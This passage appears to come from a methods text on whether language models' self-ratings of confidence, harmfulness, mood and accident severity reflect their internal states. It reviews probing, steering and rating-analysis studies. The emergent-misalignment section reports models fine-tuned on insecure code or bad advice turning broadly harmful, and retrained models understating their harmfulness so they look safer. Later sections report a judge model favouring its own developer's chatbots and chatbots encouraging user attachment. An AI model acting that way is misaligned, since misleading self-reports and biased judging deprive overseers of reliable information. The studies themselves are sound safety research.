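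In Kumaran's study, by contrast, steering with a direction built from stated confidence did change decisions. One likely reason is that the rating and the decision concerned the same answer, whereas a risk questionnaire and a card game have little in common. A researcher testing the frightening passage should likewise compare an accident's severity rating with a decision about that accident, not with a general measure of caution.

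### Self-ratings of harmfulness after fine-tuning

Researchers can also change a model's behaviour by training and check whether its self-ratings change too. Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with security flaws, can make it harmful on unrelated subjects, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either wrong answers to trivia questions or insecure code. They then trained these models again on correct answers or secure code to reverse the effect. Including the three original models, this gave them 15 models.

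The researchers measured conduct by giving each model 320 prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, collecting ten replies to each, and having GPT-4.1 score the worst one. They measured self-ratings by asking each model in four formats whether it was harmless or harmful. Depending on the format, the model chose a word, picked a point on a labelled scale, gave a number, or answered an unrelated question in one of two languages, each of which stood for one of the traits. The language format is useful because it avoids both numbers and self-description.

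Across the 15 models, the correlation between self-rated and measured harmfulness was 0.79. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models trained on wrong trivia averaged 0.71 for measured harmfulness and 0.62 for self-rated harmfulness. After the corrective training, measured harmfulness averaged 0.43 and self-rated harmfulness 0.14. The self-ratings fell more than measured harmfulness did, which made the corrected models look much safer than they were.

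The correlation is weaker evidence than it may seem, because much of it comes from the difference between the original models, which scored low on both measures, and the harmful ones, which scored high on both. The format also affected the self-ratings, and the models trained on trivia rated themselves least harmful when they had to give a number. Vaugrante and colleagues point out that the training may also have taught the models to describe themselves as harmful without examining their own behaviour.

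Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found that how well a model's description of itself matches its behavior depends on the training data. They trained Qwen 2.5 32B models on six kinds of bad examples, then showed each model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which it resembled more. They measured harm as the share of prompts for which at least one of ten replies was clearly harmful.

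| Training data | Chose the misaligned description | Prompts with a harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, extreme-sports or bad medical advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Bad security advice | 0% | 97% |
| Bad legal advice | 0% | 92% |

The model trained on bad security advice was among the most harmful, yet it identified with the aligned system every time. The models also differed in which of their own replies they recognised. When shown one of its own very harmful replies and an alternative, the model trained on financial advice picked its own 99% of the time. The model trained on insecure code did so only 14% of the time, but it recognised 97% of its harmless replies.

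A model's self-ratings can match its conduct even if it lacks self-knowledge. Weckauff and colleagues suggest that harmful training may lead a model to play a malicious character. Such a character gives bad advice and, when asked, describes itself as malicious. The model could give both responses by playing this role, without assessing its behaviour.

Their experiment also had the models rate the harmfulness of their own replies, a task closer to severity ratings. All the models rated harmless replies too high and harmful ones too low. The models that called themselves misaligned were no better at this than the ones that called themselves aligned. So a model can describe its general character accurately and still misjudge particular cases.

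### Habits in behaviour

Measuring behaviour avoids the rating scale, but behaviour can also depend on how the prompt is worded. GPT-4o withheld 72% of its SimpleQA answers when Kumaran's prompt included the warning and 35% when it didn't, although the answers and confidence ratings were the same. An abstention rate alone is therefore weak evidence of how sure a model is.

A frightening passage could have the same effect as the warning. Qwen3-4B almost stopped gambling when Tak and colleagues gave it a fear prompt, even though the question included the odds. To check for this, the researcher can offer the model a bet with the same payoffs on drawing a red ball from a bag in which 92 of 100 balls are red. If the passage makes the model refuse this bet as often as it withholds its answers, the passage has probably made it more cautious about any risk. If the model still accepts the bet but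 withholds more answers, it is more likely that the passage lowered its confidence in those answers.

A model trained to sound modest after upsetting material may also withhold more answers, so its stated confidence and its abstention rate would change together even though its assessment of its answers hasn't changed. Checking whether the newly withheld answers are wrong can't rule this out, because a model that had only become more cautious would first withhold the answers it was least sure of, and those tend to be wrong more often.

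The same applies to severity. A model may rate a warehouse fire as more severe and also send the only ambulance there because both responses seem caring.

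## Comparing ratings with the model's internal states

A habit of sounding caring can affect both ratings and decisions, so a researcher with access to the model's activations can examine them while the model reads about an accident, before anyone asks it for a rating or a decision. If the frightening passage has already changed the activations that encode severity, the habit becomes a less likely explanation for the rise from 5.8 to 6.9. This test requires a way to measure severity in the activations without relying on the ratings.

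### Building and checking a probe

For each probe, Martorell and Bianchi had the model answer 20 to 24 neutral questions in two opposite moods, such as happy and sad. A model processes text in successive *layers*, each of which revises the activations for every token. At each layer, they averaged the activations over each reply and gave every activation a weight:

weight = (mean in happy replies − mean in sad replies) ÷ variance within each group

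Suppose one activation differs by 2 between happy and sad replies and has a variance of 0.5, while another differs by 20 and has a variance of 200. Dividing each difference by the variance gives weights of 4 and 0.1. Without this division, the second activation would dominate the probe just because it fluctuates more. This was a problem in the Gemma 3 models, where a single activation accounts for much of the variance. To score a new text, the researcher multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results.

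Martorell and Bianchi then chose the layer whose probe best separated 40 new texts, 20 expressing each state. At the chosen layers, the average scores of the two groups differed by 1.54 to 6.29 standard deviations (SD). These figures somewhat overstate the separation because they come from the same texts used to choose the layer.

A probe that separates happy texts from sad ones may still fail in a real conversation, so the researchers ran two more checks that didn't use the ratings. First, they steered each model in opposite directions along the probe and had another model judge which of the two replies sounded happier. The judge picked the expected reply in 63% to 97% of pairs, depending on the model and the state. Second, they told the models mid-conversation to reply "in the happiest way possible" or in the saddest, deleted the instruction, and scored the replies. The scores differed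 in the expected direction in all 32 combinations of model and state, and the difference was significant in 31.

Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge that these checks don't show that the probe measures anything beyond how happy a reply sounds. But they argue that a rating is a poor measure of the model's state if it doesn't even follow the tone of the model's last reply.

A probe for confidence can be trained on whether the model's answers match the answer key, instead of on moods the model was instructed to adopt. A probe for severity can be trained on descriptions that differ only in how many people were hurt. Training either probe to predict the model's own ratings would undermine the comparison. If the ratings reflected a habit of sounding modest, the probe would learn to detect that habit, and its agreement with the ratings would not show that they reflect the model's assessments.

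### Before and after the question

In the models discussed here, a token's activations depend only on that token and the text before it. The activations for an accident description are therefore the same whether or not a rating question follows, so a probe score computed from them can't reflect the question or the response scale.

After the question, the activations also reflect the request, and at the last token they contain the number the model is about to write. A close match between probe and rating then could mean that the rating reflects the state, that the question produced the state, or that the probe has picked up the rating itself. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations from a reading taken after the question alone, but adding one from before it shows whether the state was already there and how much the question changed it.

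### Steering, patching, noising and swapping

A signal measured before the question can match the rating closely without affecting it. To test for an effect, the researcher has to change the signal and see whether the rating changes.

| Intervention | What the researcher does | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Adds a direction to the activations | Whether changing the signal changes the rating |
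| Patching | Corrupts the input, then restores one activation pattern from a clean run | Whether that pattern is enough to bring back the rating |
| Noising | Replaces one activation pattern with an average | Whether the rating depends on that pattern |
| Swapping | Replaces one activation pattern with the pattern from another question | Whether the pattern carries confidence from one question to another |

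To control for the effect of merely disrupting the model, researchers repeat the intervention at a nearby token that shouldn't matter, or with a random vector of the same size.

### Confidence stored at the end of the answer

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, used all four interventions to find out when a model works out its confidence. The model might work it out only when asked for a rating, by looking back at the question and answer. Or it might judge the answer while producing it, store the result, and retrieve it when asked.

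The main experiments used Gemma 3 27B and trivia questions. The prompt contained a question, the model's earlier answer, a line break, and a request to choose one of ten confidence levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The prompt ended with a colon, and the model then gave its rating without written reasoning. The model processes the line break before it reaches the request, so if its internal state at the line break already represents confidence, it did not compute that confidence in response to the request.

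To build a steering direction, Kumaran and colleagues compared 25 answers rated "Almost certain" with 25 rated "No chance". All 50 were correct, so the direction can't simply encode whether an answer is right. Adding it at the line break raised the model's rating, and subtracting it lowered the rating. Steering also worked at the final colon, but not at two control positions, the token right after the line break and an earlier colon in the instructions. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25 of the model's 62 at the line break and in layers 30 to 35 at the final colon, which suggests that the signal forms at the line break and reaches the colon later.

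The patching experiment used 200 answers with high ratings and replaced the words of each answer with an average over other answers. Confidence fell to the lowest level. Restoring the original activations at the line break, in layer 25 alone, brought back 24.3% of the lost confidence. Restoring them at the next token brought back none. Patching the colon in late layers restored nearly all of it, which is expected because the model computes its rating directly from those activations.

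Noising the line break or the colon partly disrupted the ratings, while noising the control token did not. Kumaran and colleagues then swapped the line break's activations between answers to test whether they store confidence or just the content of the answer. Inserting activations from a low-confidence answer into a high-confidence one lowered the rating, and the reverse swap raised it. Swaps between two answers with similar confidence were the control, because they introduce just as much foreign content. The rating changed more when the two answers differed in confidence, so the line break carries a signal about confidence that works even with a different question.

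They also blocked attention from the final colon to the question or the answer. This changed about 10% of ratings, no more than in a control condition, which counts against the idea that the model computes confidence from scratch at the colon. With a shorter prompt, blocking attention from the colon to the line break changed about 21% of ratings.

Some ratings also depend on information that doesn't pass through the stored signal. Blocking every later token from drawing on the answer changed 70% of the ratings. When only the line break could draw on it, 40% still changed, so many ratings depended on information that reached the colon in some other way. Some of that information could come from the words of the request, which the model processes after the line break. Kumaran and colleagues call storage and retrieval the dominant process but not the only one.

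The main findings held for ratings from 0 to 100, for mathematics and exam questions, and for Qwen 2.5 7B. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model, patching and swapping at the line break worked but noising did not. Noising may have failed because the signal was also spread over the model's written reasoning, so removing one copy made no difference.

### What the stored signal contains

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the stored signal is just token confidence, using six summaries of the answer's token probabilities, such as their mean and minimum. Together, the summaries explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, and the activations at the line break explained a further 38%. Interventions at the token just before the answer, from which the model produces the answer's first word, had no effect on the rating. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model evaluates how well the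 answer fits the question, separately from the process that generates the answer.

That evaluation isn't necessarily more accurate than token confidence. Mean token confidence separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than the stated ratings did (AUROC 0.75 versus 0.71). The additional 38% is variation in the model's stated confidence, and part of it could be a bias, such as a preference for familiar names. The earlier abstention experiments support this, since the part of stated confidence that token confidence couldn't explain predicted abstention but not correctness.

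The signal at the line break comes before the response scale, so it can't be a habit of writing 95, and it is useful for studying the effect of the frightening passage. Kumaran and colleagues didn't test whether context changes the stored signal or only the final step, but they suggest testing this with instructions to respond confidently or uncertainly. A researcher could place the frightening passage before the question and answer, record the activations at the line break, and insert them into a run without the passage. If confidence then falls from 92 towards 78, the passage had already changed something before the request for a rating appeared.

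If confidence stays at 92, the result is less clear. In the patching experiment, restoring a single layer recovered only about a quarter of the lost confidence, so a small effect could easily go unnoticed. The researcher should first check how far the rating moves when the activations come from an ordinary answer with a confidence of 78.

The researcher could also put the passage between the line break and the request. The passage then can't affect the activations at the line break, so any fall in confidence must arise later. That fall could still be a real change in assessment, because the model can reconsider the answer after reading the passage.

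### Accuracy and stated confidence

Kumaran and colleagues built their direction from the model's own ratings, so it can show where stated confidence comes from but not whether that confidence matches a separate internal estimate of accuracy. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) looked for such an estimate in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

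The researchers trained one probe to predict accuracy. They gave each model problems to solve, without mentioning confidence, and measured how often it solved each problem in 50 attempts. The probe read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's scores had a correlation of 0.80 with the model's success rate. They trained a second probe on a different prompt, which asked the model to rate its confidence that it could solve the problem, without solving it.

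The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In the Qwen model, the cosine between the accuracy and confidence probes stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar also compared the ten directions most predictive of accuracy with the ten most predictive of confidence, and the two sets were about as far apart as random ones. They conclude that the model contains the information needed for accurate ratings but doesn't use it when stating its confidence.

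The accuracy probe may not be detecting the model's own assessment, though. It uses activations from before the model answers, so it could rely on the topic, length or difficulty of the problem. The simulated rater in an earlier section showed that difficulty alone can predict correctness well. The activations contain information that predicts correctness, but the model may not have used it to judge its chances.

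The angle also depends on how the researcher computes the directions. When Miao and Ungar subtracted average activations instead of fitting probes, the cosine between the accuracy and confidence directions reached +0.26 for the prompt that asked only for a rating. It fell as low as −0.63 for a prompt that asked for both a rating and a solution. They call this "reasoning contamination" because they think solving the problem interferes with the rating. But they report taking the activations before the model began to write, and the prompt asked for the rating first. The difference in wording between the two prompts could therefore explain the change on its own.

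Their steering results show that a researcher can easily move a rating without learning what it measures. They derived a confidence direction by asking about the same problems with 11 prompts designed to produce different levels of confidence, from low to high. Steering with this direction moved Mistral-7B's mean confidence on mathematics problems from 64.7 down to 23.1 or up to 99.0, although the problems were the same and the model wasn't solving them. The steering may have changed the model's view of its chances of solving the problems. But because the direction came from prompts that encouraged high or low ratings, it may just as well control how confident the model says it is.

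They then used steering to improve calibration. For each problem, they steered the model until its stated confidence matched the accuracy probe's estimate of the chance of success. Calibration error fell from 14.9 to 3.7 points for Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen. This confirms that the probe's estimates are useful, but printing them would also have improved calibration, so the result doesn't show that steering helped the models report an assessment of their own.

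The two studies are compatible because the ratings were collected at different points. In the experiments by Kumaran and colleagues, the model rated an answer already in its context, and the signal formed once that answer was complete. Miao and Ungar asked for a rating before the model had answered.

### Four affective states over a conversation

*Don't Ask* tested whether a model's ratings of its own state match the readings of probes built without those ratings. Martorell and Bianchi studied eight Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model had 100 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user. After every turn, the researchers used separate copies of the conversation to ask the model to rate, from 0 to 9, how happy, interested, focused and impulsive it was.

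The ratings and the probe scores often moved in opposite directions. From the first turn to the last, the ratings of happiness, interest and focus rose by 0.46 to 0.86 points on average, while the matching probe scores fell by 0.33 to 0.63 SD. Both rose only for impulsivity.

Martorell and Bianchi then removed these trends and compared ratings with probe scores within each turn. The table shows how many standard deviations (SD) higher the rating was when the probe score was 1 SD higher, averaged over the models.

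| State | Probe before the question | Probe after the question |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Interest | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Focus | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Impulsivity | 0.03 | 0.09 |

Across all 32 combinations of model and state, the probe explained 1.0% of the variation in ratings before the question and 8.4% after it.

The two readings come from different times, and the first averages over a whole reply while the second uses only the token at which the model starts its answer. To separate these differences, Martorell and Bianchi also took a reading at the start of the model's next ordinary reply, when the user had continued the conversation instead of asking for a rating. The association for that reading was between −0.02 and 0.04, so the rating question itself accounts for the stronger link.

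The question also shifted the probe scores by a median of 3.1 SD from their values at the start of an ordinary reply. A question about the length of the last response shifted them by the same median amount. Both questions asked the model to output only a number, and the switch from conversation to a one-digit answer may cause much of the shift. If so, the shift may reflect the format of the reply more than the model's mood.

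The conversations largely did not keep their order on the probe, which matters more than a uniform shift would. Probe scores at the starts of two consecutive ordinary replies had a median correlation of 0.50, but the median was only 0.12 when a question about feelings came between them. The rating was also associated specifically with the state its own question produced, rather than with any disturbed state. When Martorell and Bianchi read the probe after the question about length, its association with the rating was only 0.01 to 0.07.

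Asking the model how it had felt while writing its last response, instead of how it felt now, raised the association with the earlier probe score by at most 0.05.

### Steering the affective states

Steering along a probe moved the matching rating as expected in 25 of the 32 combinations, and the opposite way in two. On average, the difference between steering down and steering up was 2.1 points for happiness and 0.9 to 1.0 points for the other states. The models therefore seem to use the probe directions when producing ratings.

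A comparison with random directions weakens this conclusion. In the two smallest Llama models, Martorell and Bianchi also steered along 20 random directions of the same size. The probe changed the rating more than any of them did in only four of eight cases. In Llama 1B, for example, the interest probe moved the rating by 0.70 points, while one random direction moved it by 3.83.

The timing of the steering matters even more for judging whether the ratings reflect the model's internal states. In Llama 3B, steering only the conversation before the question moved the probe scores for the model's last response by 9 to 16 times their normal spread, yet barely changed three of the four ratings. For the fourth, focus, it produced 29% of the full effect. Steering only from the question onwards produced 68% to 104% of the full effect. If the rating reflected a state that already existed in the conversation,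 changing that state should have changed the rating. The steering seems instead to affect what the model does once the question arrives, which could be forming a new judgement about its mood or choosing a number.

The ratings were also not specific to the states they were meant to measure. Each rating should be most strongly associated with the probe for the same state, but this was true in only 9 of the 32 combinations. In Llama 8B, the happiness rating had an association of 0.77 with the interest probe and 0.10 with the happiness probe. Similarity between the probes explained little of this mismatch. The models' ratings of themselves were also associated nearly as strongly with their ratings of the user as with their ratings of "the assistant".

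Larger models were better at distinguishing between themselves and the user. But their ratings did not follow the state before the question any more closely, and were no more specific to the matching probe.

Martorell and Bianchi used one wording and one scale, and the models answered without reasoning first. They warn that the probe after the question reads the same computation that produces the rating. The stronger association may therefore come partly from the probe detecting the number the model is about to give.

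### Confidence that changes when the answer doesn't

A rating can sometimes carry information that the model's answer leaves out. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered activations in eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters and asked them whether their computation had changed. As in the concept-injection experiments, the models also received the same question in control trials where nothing was altered. They rated their confidence in each reply.

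Over 11,216 pairs of altered and unaltered trials from two of the models, the models' replies distinguished the two kinds of trial no better than chance (AUROC 0.5007). But when Ferrara trained a simple probe on each model's activations, it told altered from unaltered trials with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in the other, where chance is 50%. Probes trained on many activations and few examples can find patterns in noise, so Ferrara retrained each one 200 times on shuffled labels. None of the retrained probes did as well as the original. In later layers, closer to where the model produces its reply, the probes trained on the correct labels made no errors on 48 test cases.

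Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct always replied that nothing had changed, so the AUROC of its replies was exactly 0.500. But its mean confidence in that reply was 0.858 when nothing had changed and 0.620 when something had. The confidence ratings separated the two kinds of trial with an AUROC of 0.647.

This was the largest of eight estimates, one for each model, and Ferrara did not correct for selecting it. Only one other model, GLM-4-9B, showed a similar pattern, and its result was borderline. The drop in confidence also does not show that Qwen had detected the alteration. Disrupting its activations might lower any rating it gives, and a control rating, such as the formality of a letter, would help to test this. Still, a researcher who asked only for a yes or no would have concluded that no information about the alteration reached the model's output.

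### Why confidence and affect may differ

Gemma 3 27B appears in both *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* and *Don't Ask*, so neither the size nor the type of model can fully explain why a stored signal influenced confidence ratings while earlier states hardly influenced mood ratings. A confidence rating concerns a particular answer in the text, which the model can evaluate as soon as it is complete. That evaluation may be useful even when nobody asks for a rating, for example in deciding whether to correct a mistake. A model may have no comparable reason to keep track of how happy it is, and may form an answer only when asked.

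The methods also differ. Kumaran and colleagues searched for activations that predict the rating, whereas Martorell and Bianchi built their probes without using the ratings. Miao and Ungar also built an accuracy probe without the ratings, and they too found little overlap with stated confidence. Part of the contrast may therefore come from how the researchers chose their directions. Researchers could test this by building a direction from happiness ratings and looking for a stored signal at the end of each reply. They could also build a confidence probe from the answer key and test whether it predicts the rating before the model is asked for it.

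### A test for severity ratings

None of these four studies tests severity ratings. The steering experiments on damaged buildings and moral judgements come closest, but they used directions for emotions such as fear and disgust, not a probe for severity. So it is unclear whether a model judges the severity of an accident while reading about it or only when someone asks. Like confidence, severity concerns something in the text, but a model has less reason to work it out unprompted than to check its own answer.

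A researcher could train a severity probe on pairs of descriptions that differ only in the number of people hurt. The probe might learn to detect large numbers rather than severity, so the researcher should also test it on accidents in which a hundred people escaped unharmed. It should also work on types of accident that were not in the training set, and on differences other than the number of victims, such as the difference between a bruise and a lost leg.

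The researcher would then read the probe at the end of each accident description and again after the rating question, with and without the frightening passage. Suppose the rating again rises from 5.8 to 6.9.

| Probe before the question | Probe after the question | Best-supported explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | The passage changed the assessment while the model was reading |
| Stays the same | Rises | The assessment changed only when the model had to give a rating, or the probe has picked up the rating itself |
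| Stays the same | Stays the same | A reporting shift, or a change in assessment that the probe can't detect |

Like a rating, a probe score can shift although the assessment stays the same. If *v* stands for the probe's weights and *h* for the activations, the score is v · h. Suppose the frightening passage adds the same pattern *f* to the activations for everything the model reads afterwards. The score becomes

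v · (h + f) = v · h + v · f

Every description now scores higher by v · f, even if the model judges each accident as before. The 3.1 SD shift after a question about length shows that such changes can be large. The researcher should also score descriptions of burnt toast and late trains. If their scores rise as much as those of the accidents, the probe's scores before the question are no longer evidence of a change specific to accidents. Adding a neutral passage of the same length would show how much the scores change with any added text.

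To test whether the model uses the severity signal, the researcher should steer along the severity probe only while the model reads the description, before it reaches the question. If the rating rises, something the model stored while reading influenced it. If the rating rises only when steering continues through the question, steering may be acting on the reporting step. In either case, steering by the same amount in a random direction should have less effect.

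Even steering that stops before the question could raise the rating without changing the model's assessment of the damage, by strengthening a general sense that the situation calls for concern. The researcher can check for this by asking for estimates of deaths and costs under the same steering, and by having the model rate letters and speeches. All these tests require access to activations, which companies rarely give outsiders for their leading models. The four studies used open models with at most 27 billion parameters, so their results may not hold for the most capable systems.

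## Analysing the ratings: a worked example

A researcher who can't see a model's activations can still combine the tests that need only ratings and decisions. The analysis below does this for the frightening passage, using invented data. It is meant to determine separately whether the passage changed the model's assessment of the accidents and whether it changed the model's assessment of its own answers.

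### Predictions fixed in advance

The researcher has 60 accident descriptions, 60 business letters, 60 factual questions that the model has already answered, and 60 sentences. The prompt has ten versions, each with its own frightening passage, a neutral passage of the same length and style, and its own wording of the rating questions. The model rates every item five times after each passage in each version, always in a new request. That makes 6,000 ratings per measure.

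As before, formality is the control for severity and clarity is the control for confidence. The model also rates severity, formality and confidence on a second scale of five words, which for severity runs from "minor" to "catastrophic". It then decides whether to send the only ambulance to each accident or hold it for a later call, and whether to give or withhold each answer, with fixed payoffs.

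Before collecting any of these ratings, the researcher writes down what each explanation predicts.

| Explanation | Severity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Changed assessment | Rises more than formality, with stronger words and more ambulances sent | Falls more than clarity, with weaker words and more answers withheld |
| General reporting shift | Formality rises about as much | Clarity falls about as much |
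| Habit with numbers | Words and ambulance decisions stay the same | Words and withheld answers stay the same |

A pilot without any passage shows how much the model's words and decisions should change. The model withheld 14% of the answers it rated about 92 and 38% of those it rated about 78. It usually called the first group "almost certain" and the second "likely". If the passage really lowers the model's confidence from 92 to 78, the model should withhold about 38% of its answers. Likewise, the model sent the ambulance to 45% of the accidents it rated about 6 and to 70% of those it rated about 7.

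A researcher who has several measures for each target but made no predictions could later emphasise whichever result favoured a preferred explanation. Filing the plan publicly beforehand (*pre-registration*) guards against this. Sunkavalli pre-registered the essay audit and reported two planned tests that found no effect.

### The difference in differences

The table shows the mean results, with the words coded from 1 to 5.

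| Measure | Neutral passage | Frightening passage | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity, 0 to 10 | 5.8 | 6.9 | +1.1 |
| Formality, 0 to 10 (control) | 5.7 | 5.8 | +0.1 |
| Severity in words | 3.1 | 3.6 | +0.5 |
| Formality in words (control) | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Accidents sent the ambulance | 45% | 66% | +21 points |
| Confidence, 0 to 100 | 92 | 78 | −14 |
| Clarity, 0 to 100 (control) | 91 | 78 | −13 |
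| Confidence in words | 4.6 | 4.6 | 0.0 |
| Answers withheld | 14% | 15% | +1 point |

Subtracting the control's change from the target's, as in the earlier examples, gives the *difference in differences*:

effect = (target after − target before) − (control after − control before)

"Before" stands for the neutral passage and "after" for the frightening one. The effect is (6.9 − 5.8) − (5.8 − 5.7) = 1.0 for severity and (78 − 92) − (78 − 91) = −1 for confidence. Almost none of the rise in severity appears in the control, but almost all of the fall in confidence does.

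*CompanionBench* (2026) uses the same method to test whether a model that scores chatbots favours those from its own developer. A plain comparison of scores can't settle this, because those chatbots might be better. The researchers subtracted the other judges' mean score from each score that GPT-5.1 gave a conversation. They then compared this difference for OpenAI's chatbots with the difference for chatbots unrelated to any of the judges. Even after they left out GPT-5.1's scores for itself, it favoured OpenAI's chatbots by 0.169 points in English and 0.263 in Chinese.

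The subtraction relies on the assumption that a general shift adds the same amount to both ratings. This assumption can fail badly near the ends of a scale.

### How the ends of a scale mislead the formula

Suppose a passage makes the model add 1 to every rating but changes none of its assessments. The target rises from 6 to 7. The control starts at 9.5 on a scale that stops at 10, with half of its ratings at 9 and half at 10. The 9s become 10s, the 10s can't rise, and the mean goes up only to 10. The formula then gives

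(7 − 6) − (10 − 9.5) = 0.5

This looks like a half-point change in assessment, although no assessment changed. Collecting more ratings would make the estimate more precise but would not correct it. If the target started at 9.5 and the control at 6, the same push would give −0.5, which could cancel a real half-point rise.

Economists have the same difficulty with outcomes that have limits, such as counts, which can't fall below zero. Lee and Lee (2025), in *Difference in Differences, Ratio in Ratios, and Ratio in Odds Ratios*, say that using the formula on such outcomes is problematic and recommend models suited to the type of outcome.

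Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had to check whether a ceiling effect had produced their main result. They asked eight models to score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. Of 192,000 requests, 185,271 produced a usable score. In one condition, the prompt contained only the task, the text and the scoring rules. In another, it also described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers drew that earlier score at random from between 0 and 3.99, so it carried no information about the text.

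The extra lines lowered the scores of seven of the eight models by more than the choice of texts could easily explain. The fall was 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and 0.03 for Llama 3.3 70B. But a text that already scores 5 can only score lower, so anything that changes its score will lower it.

To check this, Kapetanovic and colleagues looked at the 60 combinations of model and text with a mean score between 3.0 and 4.5 in the plain condition. Scores fell in 50 of the 60, and the average change was −0.23. Across all the combinations, falls tended to be larger near the ceiling, but this link became uncertain after they allowed for differences between models and types of task. The ceiling may have added to the effect, but it can't be the only cause.

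In another experiment, GPT-4.1 sorted 219 commercial messages into three categories instead of rating them on a scale. Its accuracy against human labels fell from 76.3% to 68.5% when the prompt included a wrong earlier label. The categories have no maximum, so a ceiling can't explain the drop. The model may have judged the messages differently or may have deferred to the label.

The bottom of a scale can cause as much trouble. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight chatbots encourage users' emotional attachment to them. A model played the user in 800 conversations. The user grew more attached in some of these, but not in the control conversations. Two judge models scored each reply on seven behaviours, from 0 (sets a boundary) through 1 (neutral) to 3 (actively encourages the attachment).

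Claude Sonnet 4 gave 52.4% of the replies a score of 0, while GPT-5.2 gave a 0 to only 8.9% and mostly gave a 1 instead. The two judges still ranked the eight chatbots almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.98. However, their scores led to different conclusions on 10 of 24 planned comparisons between control conversations and conversations with one type of growing attachment. In seven of those ten, the direction of the effect also differed.

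Singh and colleagues attribute the disagreement to a floor effect. GPT-5.2 gave a 1 to all the replies that Claude would separate into 0 and 1. That shrinks the difference between conversations but can't by itself reverse it. The reversals may come from what the scores mean. In an ordinary conversation, a chatbot has no boundary to set, so a judge may call its replies neutral and give them a 1. When a user presses for affection and the chatbot declines, the same judge may give a 0. The chatbot would then seem to encourage attachment less when pressed for affection than in an ordinary conversation.

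Singh and colleagues also switched from their pre-registered comparison of means to a test based on ranks, because so many scores for some chatbots were at the floor. They recorded the change, so readers can see that they made it after filing their plan.

### Allowing for the ends of the scale

The simplest remedy is a control that starts with the same mean rating as the target, but the researcher should also compare how many ratings are at the ends of the scale. A control with a mean of 5.7 could consist largely of 1s and 10s, and the 10s couldn't rise. After the frightening passage, 4% of the severity ratings and 2% of the formality ratings are at 10, too few to matter much.

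A wider scale helps only if its top label describes something more extreme. If the top label is still "extremely formal", a scale from 0 to 20 covers the same range of formality as one from 0 to 10. Changing the label to "the most formal letter imaginable" extends that range. Both passages must be rated on the same new scale, since *Change the Number, Change the Answer* found that changing the scale is enough to change the ratings.

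A statistical model called a *Tobit model* can also allow for the limits of the scale. It treats a rating of 10 as "10 or more" and estimates how far the ratings would have gone on an unlimited scale. *The As-If Machine* (2026) used one to analyse people's attitudes to policy after they had seen personalised AI scenarios about distant risks. In one of its experiments, the scenarios raised the share of people at the top of the scale by 7 to 11 percentage points on all seven questions, and the Tobit estimates were larger than the ordinary ones. In the other, under 1% of answers to a question about the budget of the US National Institutes of Health were at the top, and the Tobit model changed the estimate only from 0.12 to 0.13.

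A Tobit model couldn't fix the problem in the example with the control at 9.5. Every control rating ends at 10, so there are no ratings below the limit from which to estimate how far they moved.

### Moved thresholds and moved assessments

The words need a different kind of model, because coding them from 1 to 5 and taking the mean assumes that the step from "minor" to "moderate" is as large as the step from "severe" to "catastrophic", which may not be true. *Ordered-response models* don't make this assumption. They give each accident a position on a continuous scale and each word a threshold on that scale. The further an accident lies above a word's threshold, the more likely the AI is to choose that word or a stronger one.

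Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, use a version called the *graded response model*:

P(rating is k or higher) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−α(θ − βₖ)))

Here θ is the position of the rated item, βₖ is the threshold for rating k, and α is how sharply the ratings respond to differences between items. Suppose α is 2, an accident has a θ of 0.5, and the threshold for "severe" is 1. The model then calls the accident "severe" or worse with a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + exp(1)), or about 27%.

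After the frightening passage, the probability is 50%. The model may now assess the accident as worse, which raises θ from 0.5 to 1. Or it may assess the accident as before but need less to call it "severe", which lowers the threshold from 1 to 0.5. The formula uses only the difference between θ and the threshold, which is zero in both cases. Raising θ by 0.5 for every accident gives the same predicted ratings as lowering every threshold by 0.5, so we couldn't tell which had happened however many ratings we collected.

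The analysis can separate a change in θ from a change in α and the thresholds only if the researcher assumes that something stayed the same. Choi and colleagues assume that the texts being scored did. They made small changes to the scoring prompt, such as typing errors, line breaks and synonyms, and had seven models score the same texts with each version. Their analysis gave each text one value of θ across all the versions, so it assigned any systematic change in the scores to α and the thresholds. This is reasonable for a typing error, which gives a model no reason to change its assessment of a text, but a frightening passage may well give it one.

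A reader of such studies should therefore check where the condition enters the formula. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), the log-odds that judge j prefers one of two candidate answers to item i in condition c are

log-odds = aⱼqᵢ + bⱼ + δ꜀ + κⱼ꜀ + chance

The quality term *q* depends on the item but not on the condition, so any average change between conditions has to go into δ, the shift common to all judges, or κ, the extra shift of one judge. If the condition made every judge see the item differently, the analysis would still count that as a shift in the judges. *Rating the Raters* makes the same choice when it treats models as stricter raters because they gave lower ratings after a change in question order.

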